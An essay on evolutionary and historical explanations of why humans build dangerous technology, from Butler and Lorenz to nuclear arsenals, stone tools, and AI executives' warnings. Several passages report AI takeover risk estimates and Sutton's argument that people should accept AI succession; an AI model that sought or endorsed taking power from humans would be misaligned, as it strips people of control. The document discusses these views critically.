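# Evolutionary Explanations of Why Humans Build Dangerous Technology, Including AI

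## What needs explaining, and what would an evolutionary explanation be?

An evolutionary explanation of dangerous technology is an attempt to explain why humans keep building things that can destroy them, based on how human bodies, minds and societies evolved. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are older examples. Artificial intelligence is the newest, and it is an odd case because the people who run the leading AI companies have said publicly and plainly, several times, that their product could end in catastrophe, yet they have continued to build it.

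### What the builders have said

On 30 May 2023, a group of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, and its *Statement on AI Risk* lists them along with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop developing AI.

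The statements of 2026 are more specific. On 23 September, Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if the world managed it poorly, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman went on to describe development so fast that people can no longer follow it or step in, according to indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that Amodei also warned that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that the models' abilities could outgrow their developers' control.

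A month later, on 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares. A prospectus has to tell investors what might hurt their investment, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that 93 of the 335 pages did this. One entry concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the company acknowledges this worry among its own people, and that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlighted Anthropic's admission that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models (the most capable in existence), and that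 their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, had warned a lecture audience about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims its makers did not intend. He said there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year it would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. He thought the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50 percent if developers took the fastest and easiest route.

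Warnings about AI's overwhelming power can also serve as advertising. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he warns about and was preparing to go public when he issued the warning. The prospectus is also weak evidence of belief, because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom CBS News consulted. But the 2023 sentence came more than three years before the share sale, and some of those who voice the fear have made sacrifices. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the leading labs are "gambling with our lives". Dividing Amodei's lower figure by five still leaves a 2% chance of killing everyone, which is far higher than the risk of collapse that engineers would knowingly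 accept in a bridge.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore called for slower progress and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also argued that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small.

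If he is right about that, part of the puzzle disappears, because a careful builder who lowers the total danger by taking part is doing something ordinary, like a cautious driver taking the wheel from a drunk one. But 10% to 25% is not very small. The estimate may mostly reflect what he expects of less careful builders, but then we still have to explain why they build.

### Four questions in one

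Wilkins asked why people like Christiano, if they believe what they say, are not "ripping the wires out of the walls". This question combines several that need separate answers.

One question concerns capacity, or why humans are able to build such technology at all. Other animals use tools, some cleverly, but none has come close to making a vaccine or a computer. Whatever explains this difference will explain penicillin as well as it explains AI, so it can't by itself explain why humans build dangerous technology.

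The ability to build dangerous technology also doesn't explain why people want to build it. Amodei began as a biologist and writes that he moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the fastest way to treatments for major diseases, including some that had struck his family. Anthropic's founders told investors in a prospectus letter that they started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). There is also money to be made. CBS News gave the company's expected value as more than $1 trillion.

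People often want things but hold back because of the danger, so an explanation must also cover why known danger doesn't stop the builders. At the UN, Altman said the industry must not accept too much risk "just because the benefits are too great and important to slow down" (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). His warning suggests that some people feel that temptation.

The last thing to explain is why these particular companies and states are now competing to build more capable AI first, and being less cautious as a result. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call for slower progress while major AI companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause.

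The people closest to the AI race disagree about how much choice there is in it. In January 2026 Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. Altman also suggested there was some choice, saying that the labs were not necessarily locked in and that companies had slowed down on their own before, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*.

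Human brains were practically the same in 1926 as in 2026. An evolutionary account based on traits people had in both years may explain why humans can build AI, but it cannot by itself explain why the race to build it began when it did or why a few firms are running it.

### Natural selection and what it leaves behind

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants whose carriers leave more copies than others do. It needs three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents in those differences (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of what they do (differential success). Bacteria in a patient on antibiotics can meet all three. A few carry a mutation that lets them survive the drug, their descendants carry it too, and before long most of the bacteria are resistant, without anyone having intended it.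 Without inheritance, the process would stop, because the drug would kill the survivors' offspring as easily as any other bacteria.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its earlier carriers survive or reproduce. The usual example is the human taste for sugar. Sweet foods in the wild were mostly ripe fruit and honey, and ancestors who liked them got more energy than those who did not. The term describes only a trait's history, so an adaptation may be useless or harmful today.

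Many traits are not adaptations. Some are by-products, which come along with traits that selection favoured but were not favoured themselves. Blood is red because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, happens to be red, and the colour itself did not help our ancestors have more children. Reading is another by-product. Almost any child can learn to read, even though writing is only about five thousand years old and few people could read for most of that time. Children read using eyes and a capacity for language that evolved long before writing.

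Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that was useful in past environments does harm in a new one. The taste for sugar is again an example. When sweet food was scarce, eating all of it was a good policy, but the same appetite leads to tooth decay and diabetes where sweet food is plentiful.

Cultural evolution is change over time in socially learned practices, some of which people copy more, or keep longer, than others. Suppose boatbuilders copy the hulls of boats that come home from storms. After some generations their boats will handle storms very well, even if no builder can say why the shape works. Copying plays the role of biological inheritance here, but it can be faster. A gene passes from parent to child once in a generation, whereas a shipyard can copy its neighbour's hull in a season.

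The last distinction is between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes how a behaviour comes about now, through motives, incentives and bodily mechanisms. For example, a child eats a sweet because it tastes good, which can be explained further by taste receptors and the brain's reward system. The ultimate explanation, about fruit and energy, accounts for why the capacity to enjoy sweetness evolved. Both explanations can be true, and the child doesn't need to know anything about energy.

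Amodei's reasons for building AI are a proximate explanation. An ultimate explanation could account for why humans have motives of that kind, and why a warning of disaster influences them as much or as little as it does. It would not justify his reasons. Nor would it show that they are a cover for something else, just as the history of fruit-eating does not show that the child does not really like the taste.

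### Why building AI cannot itself be an adaptation

Natural selection has not had time to make an inclination to build AI common. Researchers founded the field of AI in the 1950s, about three human generations ago. Suppose a gene variant inclined its carriers to build AI and for that reason gave them 10% more surviving children than other people, which would be extremely strong selection. In the simplest model, where each child inherits the variant from a single parent, the odds of carrying it (carriers divided by non-carriers) grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. If 1% of people carried it at the start, about 1.3% would carry it after three generations.

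For the variant to go from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With a 10% advantage, that takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations, which is about 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. With a 1% advantage, it takes more than 900 generations, or about 23,000 years. The example also assumes much that nobody has shown, including that building AI leads people to have more children.

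So an evolutionary account of why humans build AI has to be less direct. It can treat building AI as a by-product of an older trait. It can appeal to mismatch, where a disposition that once kept people alive now endangers them. Or it can appeal to selection acting on culture and organisations rather than genes, since that kind of selection is fast enough to have had an effect since the 1950s.

The accounts on offer are mostly of four kinds, and they correspond roughly to the questions of capacity, motive, risk acceptance and the race.

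- Evolved intelligence and tool-making: humans evolved general intelligence (the ability to solve new problems across many domains) along with a talent for learning techniques from one another, and AI is a late result.
- Evolved motives: curiosity, the pleasure of making things or the pursuit of status helped ancestors to survive and have children, and the same desires now drive people to invent.
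- Evolved risk-taking: people's responses to danger took shape where a bad gamble usually killed one person or a small band, and those responses serve them badly when the stake is everyone.
- Selection between groups: practices that bring power spread because the groups, firms or states that have them outlast or absorb the others, or because the others copy them, whatever the members would prefer.

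A competing explanation, similar to selection between groups, doesn't require evolution. Economists and political scientists would call the AI race a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

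## Where do evolutionary accounts of dangerous technology come from, and who applies them to AI?

People began using evolution to explain dangerous machines within four years of Charles Darwin publishing *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he argued that machines were evolving too and would one day rule over people. The letter is partly a joke (Butler considers the courtship of steam engines), but he also suggested how machines evolve. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and he thought this selection did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. His example was the watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might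 one day make clocks extinct.

In Butler's account, the danger comes from the sum of many ordinary choices. Each buyer only wants a better watch or a stronger engine, but people spend more and more of their lives tending machines, until the machines dominate them. This explanation does not require humans to have an urge to build dangerous things. Butler thought that people would probably be comfortable under the machines, like well-kept horses and dogs, but he still called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He answered the objection that this was impossible by saying that it proved humans were already enslaved.

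No evidence could count against that reply, because it treats keeping machines as confirmation of the theory and destroying them as taking Butler's advice. But people may keep a machine because it is useful to them, as a clock is for telling the time. Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a whole country follows the letter's recommendation. After a long quarrel about whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen, its people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

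### Tools and weapons

Butler's letter was about the evolution of machines, but the accounts that followed in the twentieth century were about the evolution of the people who make them. In 1949 Kenneth Oakley, an anthropologist at London's natural history museum, published *Man the Tool-Maker*, a handbook that treated regular tool-making as the mark of humanity. Benjamin Franklin had already called man a tool-making animal, and the idea soon needed amending, because in 1960 Jane Goodall watched wild chimpanzees in Tanzania strip the leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Oakley's idea is about the capacity to make tools, so it does not explain why humans make a spear point rather than a hide scraper.

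Raymond Dart, an Australian anatomist working in Johannesburg, made weapons central to his account of human evolution. In 1925 he had named *Australopithecus africanus*, a small-brained, upright relative of humans, from a fossil found in South Africa. In *The Predatory Transition from Ape to Man*, Dart (1953) took up the anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith's question of why the earliest gibbons, if they could already walk upright, did not use their free hands for skilled work. He answered that *Australopithecus* had used its hands to kill. He believed it hunted with clubs and blades of bone, tooth and horn, and he interpreted fractures in fossil baboon skulls as marks of blows.

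Robert Ardrey, an American playwright, made this "killer ape" famous. In *African Genesis* (1961) he described humans as nature's latest work "on the subject of the armed predator" and claimed that "weapons preceded man". On this view, natural selection favored bodies and brains that could use weapons well, so the inclination to make them would be an adaptation in the strict sense. Ardrey wondered whether Hitler had taught German youth anything or had "simply released an instinct". He also wrote that the command to love lies as deep in human nature as the command to hate, which fits poorly with the rest of his account.

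Dart had misread the fossil evidence. Bob Brain, a South African palaeontologist, compared the bones from such caves with the leftovers of living carnivores and concluded in *The Hunters or the Hunted?* (1981) that leopards and other predators had collected many of them. One skull of an early human relative has two holes that match a leopard's canine teeth. The early human relatives Dart thought were hunters were often prey. TalkOrigins' *Raymond Dart*, a short biography, also concludes that later study showed the killer-ape claims were wrong, though by then they had inspired the opening scene of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

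### Lorenz on inhibitions and weapons

In *On Aggression* (1963), Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who studied animal behaviour, gave an explanation that did not depend on those fossils. His argument begins with animals that can easily kill each other. A wolf can kill another wolf with a few bites. Doing this in every quarrel would be very harmful, so selection favoured wolves that stop when a beaten rival submits. A review, also titled *On Aggression*, summarised Lorenz's rule by saying that the most bloodthirsty predators have the most reliable inhibitions against killing their own kind. Doves can do each other little damage and the loser can fly off, so they never needed such an inhibition. But if two doves share a cage, one may slowly peck the other to death.

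Lorenz grouped humans with the doves. An unarmed person can't easily kill another quickly, and the victim can run away or plead. Then people invented axes, arrows and eventually bombs, too fast for stronger inhibitions to evolve. Weapons that work at a distance made things worse, because the killer does not see the victim's face.

Lorenz's argument is one of evolutionary mismatch. He thought humans inherited aggression and a weak inhibition against it that had once been enough, whereas Ardrey thought they inherited the use of weapons. *The Human Animal*, a historical study, notes that Ardrey did not distinguish between hunting, cannibalism and murderous rage, while Lorenz separated killing for food from killing one's own species. Lorenz had the nuclear standoff in mind. In Time's *The Patient Naturalist*, he imagined mankind divided into two camps, each able to destroy the other, and asked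 whether they would behave like doves or, as he hoped, like wolves.

Some of Lorenz's zoology was shaky. He thought that aggression builds up from inside, as hunger does, until it finds an outlet. Scott (1968), an American specialist in animal behaviour, replied that the physiological evidence was against this. Falling blood sugar causes hunger, but he knew of no comparable internal change that causes anger, which needs an outside trigger. Wolves are also less restrained toward each other than Lorenz believed. Biologists in Yellowstone National Park have found that the leading natural cause of death among the park's adult wolves is being killed by other wolves, usually from rival packs. When Lorenz turned from animals to humans, he told readers that he was leaving "the record of facts".

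### The nuclear arms race as a test

Ardrey's account explained nuclear weapons as the latest in a line of weapons going back before humanity, and implied that people would go on making more. In Lorenz's account, people were intelligent enough to build the bomb but lacked instincts that could be relied on to restrain its use.

In 1986 a group of scientists meeting in Seville, Spain, rejected the idea that biology makes war inevitable. *The Seville Statement on Violence* calls five claims "scientifically incorrect": that humans inherited a tendency to make war from animal ancestors, that genes programme people for violence, that evolution selected aggression more than other behaviour, that humans have a "violent brain", and that instinct or any other single motive causes war.

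The signatories argued that natural selection cannot have pushed aggression to its limit, because breeders who select animals for aggression quickly get hyper-aggressive ones. The argument is ingenious, but Lorenz didn't need aggression to have been maximised. Their point that modern war depends more on obedience, idealism, planning and the calculation of costs than on anger is more damaging to him. It also describes how a country builds a nuclear arsenal, which takes years of organised work by thousands of people, none of whom needs to be angry.

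The historian Azar Gat replied to the statement in *Is War in Our Nature?* (2019). He agreed that biology does not condemn humanity to war, but thought the signatories had made the opposite mistake by declaring violence absent from "our evolutionary legacy". Gat argued that violence is a tool people are equipped to use when it looks more promising than cooperation or peaceful competition. People can go without violence, though they cannot go without food. The Swiss and the Swedes have fought no foreign wars for two centuries and do not seem to miss them. He cited a survey of 49 hunter-gatherer societies in which 59% had enough deadly conflict between groups for ethnographers to report it, and 59% had some form of negotiation.

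The evidence from other apes is still disputed. In *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, Scientific American published Ferguson's critique of a *Nature* paper that explained chimpanzee killings as an adaptive strategy, and invited the paper's authors to reply.

The size of the world's nuclear arsenal is a rough test of all this. It peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, the year of the Seville meeting, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), a running count they have since updated. By the beginning of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to about 12,187, with most of the drop in the 1990s. That total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The number available for use fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017 and had risen to 9,745 by early 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over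 Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gives the same figures for 2026, and its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that the total will soon start rising too.

Politics changed between 1986 and 2017, and again between 2017 and 2026, while human biology did not. The Cold War ended, and relations between the nuclear powers later worsened again. SIPRI points to the breakdown of arms control, including the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It also notes that advocates of a larger American arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason. Differences between countries are just as hard to explain by instinct, because their people share the same evolutionary history. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while 99 had signed or joined the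 treaty banning them by the end of 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

A constant weapon-making instinct cannot by itself explain why there were more warheads in one year than in another. Mismatch accounts are harder to refute this way because, under them, a constant trait should have different effects in different surroundings, as the taste for sugar does. Lorenz's account is also harder to refute this way, because he feared that people would be bad at restraining themselves from using bombs and did not predict how many they would build.

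The record on that point is encouraging so far, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. SIPRI reports that India attacked bases that probably had nuclear roles during its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Their restraint looks more like the calculation Gat describes than the behavior of doves in a cage. Still, the eighty years without nuclear war may be partly due to luck. A smaller arsenal is also not necessarily safer, since Kristensen and colleagues describe today's forces as vastly more capable than those of the 1950s.

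### Who applies these ideas to AI

The phrase "technological adolescence", which people now use about AI, comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the film of his 1985 novel *Contact*, humans receive a message from an alien civilisation, and the main character says that if she could ask the aliens one question, it would be how they survived this stage without destroying themselves. The metaphor is a warning, but it also offers some comfort because most adolescents grow up. It describes a stage in an individual's growth rather than evolution by natural selection. Even if many civilisations reached this stage and only some survived, that would not be natural selection, because the survivors would not be leaving more offspring civilisations like themselves.

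Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division. In *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with Michael Bhaskar, he calls humans *Homo technologicus*, the technological animal. He claims that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads widely. Because invention "defaults to expansion", he argues, containing AI and synthetic biology appears impossible.

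Despite the Latin name, evolution plays little part in Suleyman's explanation, which relies on falling costs and competition between inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and leaders. His generalisation that foundational technologies spread also suffers from selection bias. A technology becomes "foundational" by spreading, so his list, which runs from pickaxes to planes, leaves out those that didn't spread. Nuclear weapons are a good counterexample, since only nine states have them after eighty years.

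Suleyman means the book as a warning. In an extract from it, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution*, Suleyman (2023) asks whether the unpredictability of technology excuses technologists from responsibility and answers "Not at all". He defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs point out that its opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible".

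Dario Amodei took Sagan's phrase for the title of an essay in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage", and this is where he describes it as turbulent and inevitable. Near the end he gives his reasons for thinking that nobody can stop AI or even slow it substantially:

- The recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. He thinks humans were probably bound to create it once they had the transistor, and arguably once they had mastered fire.
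- A company that held back would change little, because its rivals would get there almost as soon.
- Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. AI has enormous economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce a ban, so he does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

He did see a way to slow down slightly. Democracies could deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use the lead this gives them to build AI more carefully. (By September he was calling for a slower pace more generally.)

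The first of these reasons is about technology and the other two describe a collective action problem, so none of them depends on natural selection. Amodei brings in evolution afterwards, when he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, each with a species that learns to use tools, survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then makes thinking machines out of sand. The remark about fire shows at most that controlling fire was necessary for building AI, because people had controlled it for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built AI.

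Amodei's essay is a warning, but it also helps to excuse him. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, then a company that builds it is responsible only for how carefully it builds, not for AI's arrival. That may be correct, but it is a convenient belief for the head of such a company, so readers have good cause to examine his second and third reasons more closely than they would if he had no stake in AI. He rejects the belief that doom is also inevitable, calling it both false and self-fulfilling.

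*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, uses selection as an actual explanation, as Kristian Rönn and Dan Hendrycks also do. Its author imagines two countries run by AI. One devotes itself to pleasing its human population, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may take over the first. The thought experiment starts when the AI already exists, so it warns about what may happen next but doesn't explain why people built the AI. On human motives, the author suggests only that humans desire to dominate and could bring that desire to their partnership with AI, which may have no such desire itself.

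Other writers welcome the prospect. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should not resist AI taking over from them. He later set out his reasoning in four steps: humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

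The fourth step of Sutton's argument resembles selection, but it is about who ends up in charge. In the earlier steps, he explains why people build AI by pointing to curiosity and a lack of coordination. He also places AI in a cosmic sequence that runs from dust and stars to living things that copy themselves, and then to machines designed by minds. He thinks humans should be proud of bringing about this last stage. But succession need not be good even if it is inevitable, and Butler, who made nearly the same forecast, wanted machines destroyed.

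Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, want to build AI faster. The movement's best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who first wrote as Beff Jezos and bases his argument on thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends, under some conditions, to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy, which may help explain how life began. Verdon and his co-authors stretched this idea to cover all of history. They see life, intelligence, markets and AI as successively better ways to capture energy and turn it into waste heat, and conclude that people should go along with the direction the universe is already moving.

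This goes far beyond England's physics. The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out closing an AI laboratory. Civilisation also contributes little to the flow of energy. The sunlight reaching Earth carries several thousand times as much power as all human industry uses, and bare rock turns sunlight into heat too. Even if the universe tended in a particular direction, people would still need a reason to favour it. The movement uses evolution as an image to present a choice about investment and regulation as obedience to nature.

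### The charge of technological determinism

Historians use the term technological determinism, usually as a criticism, for the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and societies can only adapt. Mitcham and Fuchs do not use the term, but they make a similar complaint about Suleyman's metaphor of technology as waves that people must ride or drown in. They write that professional historians of technology would find it simplistic. But they are no more hopeful than Suleyman about controlling AI. They consider many of his proposals naive and doubt that the European Union or the United States could set rules for the world.

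The historical case against determinism relies on examples such as the bicycle. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that the familiar design was not bound to win. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many other riders thought it was unsafe. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until it started winning races. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made a similar argument about AI in *Power and Progress* (2023), saying that powerful people choose the direction of technology and could choose differently.

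These examples show that people shape which version of a technology they get, but it is less clear that they can avoid the technology altogether. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted competing telephone designs to the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876, which suggests that someone else would have invented the telephone soon even if neither of them had. Amodei's claim is about whether people can avoid a technology altogether, so the history of the bicycle does not refute it.

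His last two reasons are easier to challenge, because they are predictions about what other people will do. As Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council, the race is not a law of nature. *The Seville Statement* warned that biological pessimism could discourage people from working for peace. Believing that everyone else will keep building AI can have a similar effect, because it gives a company less reason to stop. In 1986 American and Soviet leaders also had reason to expect the other side to keep adding warheads, yet within a few years they were dismantling thousands of them. However, they could count each other's missiles, and Amodei's point about enforcement is that nobody yet has an equivalent check for AI.

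## How did humans come to accumulate technology, and why was it slow for so long?

People were making stone tools more than three million years before anyone built a steam engine. For most of that time, toolmakers used much the same techniques as their ancestors thousands of generations earlier. An explanation of why humans can build AI also has to explain why technology changed so slowly for so long.

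### The stone tool record

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Some are sharp flakes more than ten centimetres long that their makers deliberately struck off larger stones, probably to cut up food. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews later finds. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since our line separated from that of chimpanzees.) In the Oldowan tradition, which goes back about 2.9 million years, toolmakers held a stone in one hand and knocked flakes off it with another. The Acheulean tradition, which began about 1.75 million years ago, added hand-axes, large stones worked on both faces to give a long cutting edge. After that, new techniques came very slowly. Hominins were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, using fire by 780,000 years ago and perhaps much earlier, and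 making wooden spears by 400,000 years ago.

Toolmaking probably began before Lomekwi, since archaeologists are unlikely to have found the very first tools. Using the ages of known sites, Key estimates that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago.

Our ancestors may not have been the only toolmakers. Up to 15 hominin species lived during the Oldowan. Archaeologists at Nyayanga in Kenya found 2.9-million-year-old tools alongside teeth of *Paranthropus*, a large-jawed relative that later died out. If *Paranthropus* made those tools, then making tools was not enough by itself to lead a species to develop computers.

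Early toolmakers don't seem to have repeatedly lost the skill, either. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites long enough to suggest the knowledge had died out. But the record would also look continuous if the tools were so simple that people often reinvented them.

### How tools and hands shaped each other

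Learned practices and inherited traits change each other, a process biologists call gene-culture coevolution. Key describes it as a loop. If some members of a group learn to cut meat with stone flakes, those whose hands suit the work get more food and leave more children, so hands in later generations suit it better. These later generations use flakes more, depend on them more, and gain more from the next improvement. In the best-known case, which is much more recent, several herding peoples separately evolved the ability to digest milk sugar as adults, whereas most mammals lose this ability after infancy.

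Key thinks the hand offers some of the best evidence for such a loop in the Stone Age. In experiments, people with a stronger precision grip (the pinch between the thumb and the fingers) and longer fingers use stone flakes more efficiently and put less stress on their joints. Differences like these could have affected how well early toolmakers ate.

But toolmaking does not explain every useful feature of the hand. The human thumb is long compared with the fingers, which makes the pinch easier, but early hominins may have inherited this proportion rather than evolved it for making tools. Chimpanzees lack it, but the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably had it, long before the Lomekwi tools were made. Differences in this ratio among people today also have no significant effect on how well they use stone tools.

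A small projection of bone in the palm, at the base of the middle finger, is a better candidate. It stops a joint from bending back or slipping under heavy loads, such as those that hammering stone puts on the middle finger. The projection appears in a *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago, and anatomists had previously seen it only in Neanderthals and modern humans. The first hand-axes are more than 300,000 years older than this bone. So either the projection already existed and helped people make hand-axes, or generations of hand-axe use selected for it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, and too few fossil hands survive to solve it.

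Tools may have affected teeth in a similar way. Cutting and pounding food saves a lot of chewing, so small teeth would no longer have been much of a handicap. Hominins with small teeth would then have found it hard to live without tools. Key suggests comparable loops for the gut, the shoulder and the brain, but says that several are conjecture. There is almost no ancient DNA from the period to test them with.

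### When tools became too complex to reinvent

Cumulative culture is know-how that is learned from others and builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Learning from others is not enough to produce it. If every young toolmaker copies a parent but could have worked out the method alone in a few weeks, the tradition may last a million years without adding anything.

To find out when hominins passed this point, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. They also estimated how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with untrained human stoneworkers, and stones flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture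 in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges:

| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

By this measure, toolmakers did not clearly exceed what an individual could have invented until about four-fifths of the way through the stone tool record. In some of the longer sequences, the maker first shapes the stone so that a later blow will break off a flake of a planned form. The last range starts at five because people also kept making simple tools.

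The date is the latest that cumulative culture could have begun. Hominins could have been building on one another's methods long before the results exceeded the baseline. The count also covers only stone, so it misses things like nets and wooden traps, which can be more complicated than a hand-axe but rot. Still, other evidence points to roughly the same time. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because people then began fixing stone heads to wooden handles, which is very hard to learn just by watching.

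### Reasoning or copying?

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans succeed by occupying a "cognitive niche", meaning that they make their living by working out how things behave and exploiting that knowledge. A hunter can think of a new trap in an afternoon, but deer need many generations to evolve a defence against it. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) developed the idea in answer to Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought that abstract intelligence had been useless to ancestral humans and must therefore have had a designer. Pinker replied that reasoning was very useful for catching animals and living with other people, and that humans can apply the same abilities to abstract subjects by metaphor. The ability to do physics or write software would then be a by-product.

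*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) accepts that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but argues that nobody is smart enough to survive in most human habitats without learning from others. For example, the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada hunt seals in winter at breathing holes hidden under the snow. The hunter finds a hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covers most of the hole again, lays a bit of down over the gap, and waits in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. Then he strikes with a harpoon whose detachable head is tied to a line. He also needs the right clothes, a snow house and a lamp that burns seal fat, which all take as much knowledge to make.

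Two European expeditions to the Arctic show how survival can depend on local knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped John Franklin's two ships at King William Island. His crew had a large library and had set out with food for three years, but every man died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him to hunt seals, make skin clothing and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

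The comparison is not quite fair to Franklin's men, because many were ill and there were more than a hundred of them, while the Netsilik lived in much smaller groups. It also leaves out whoever invented the harpoon, and the first people to settle the Arctic, who had no locals to learn from.

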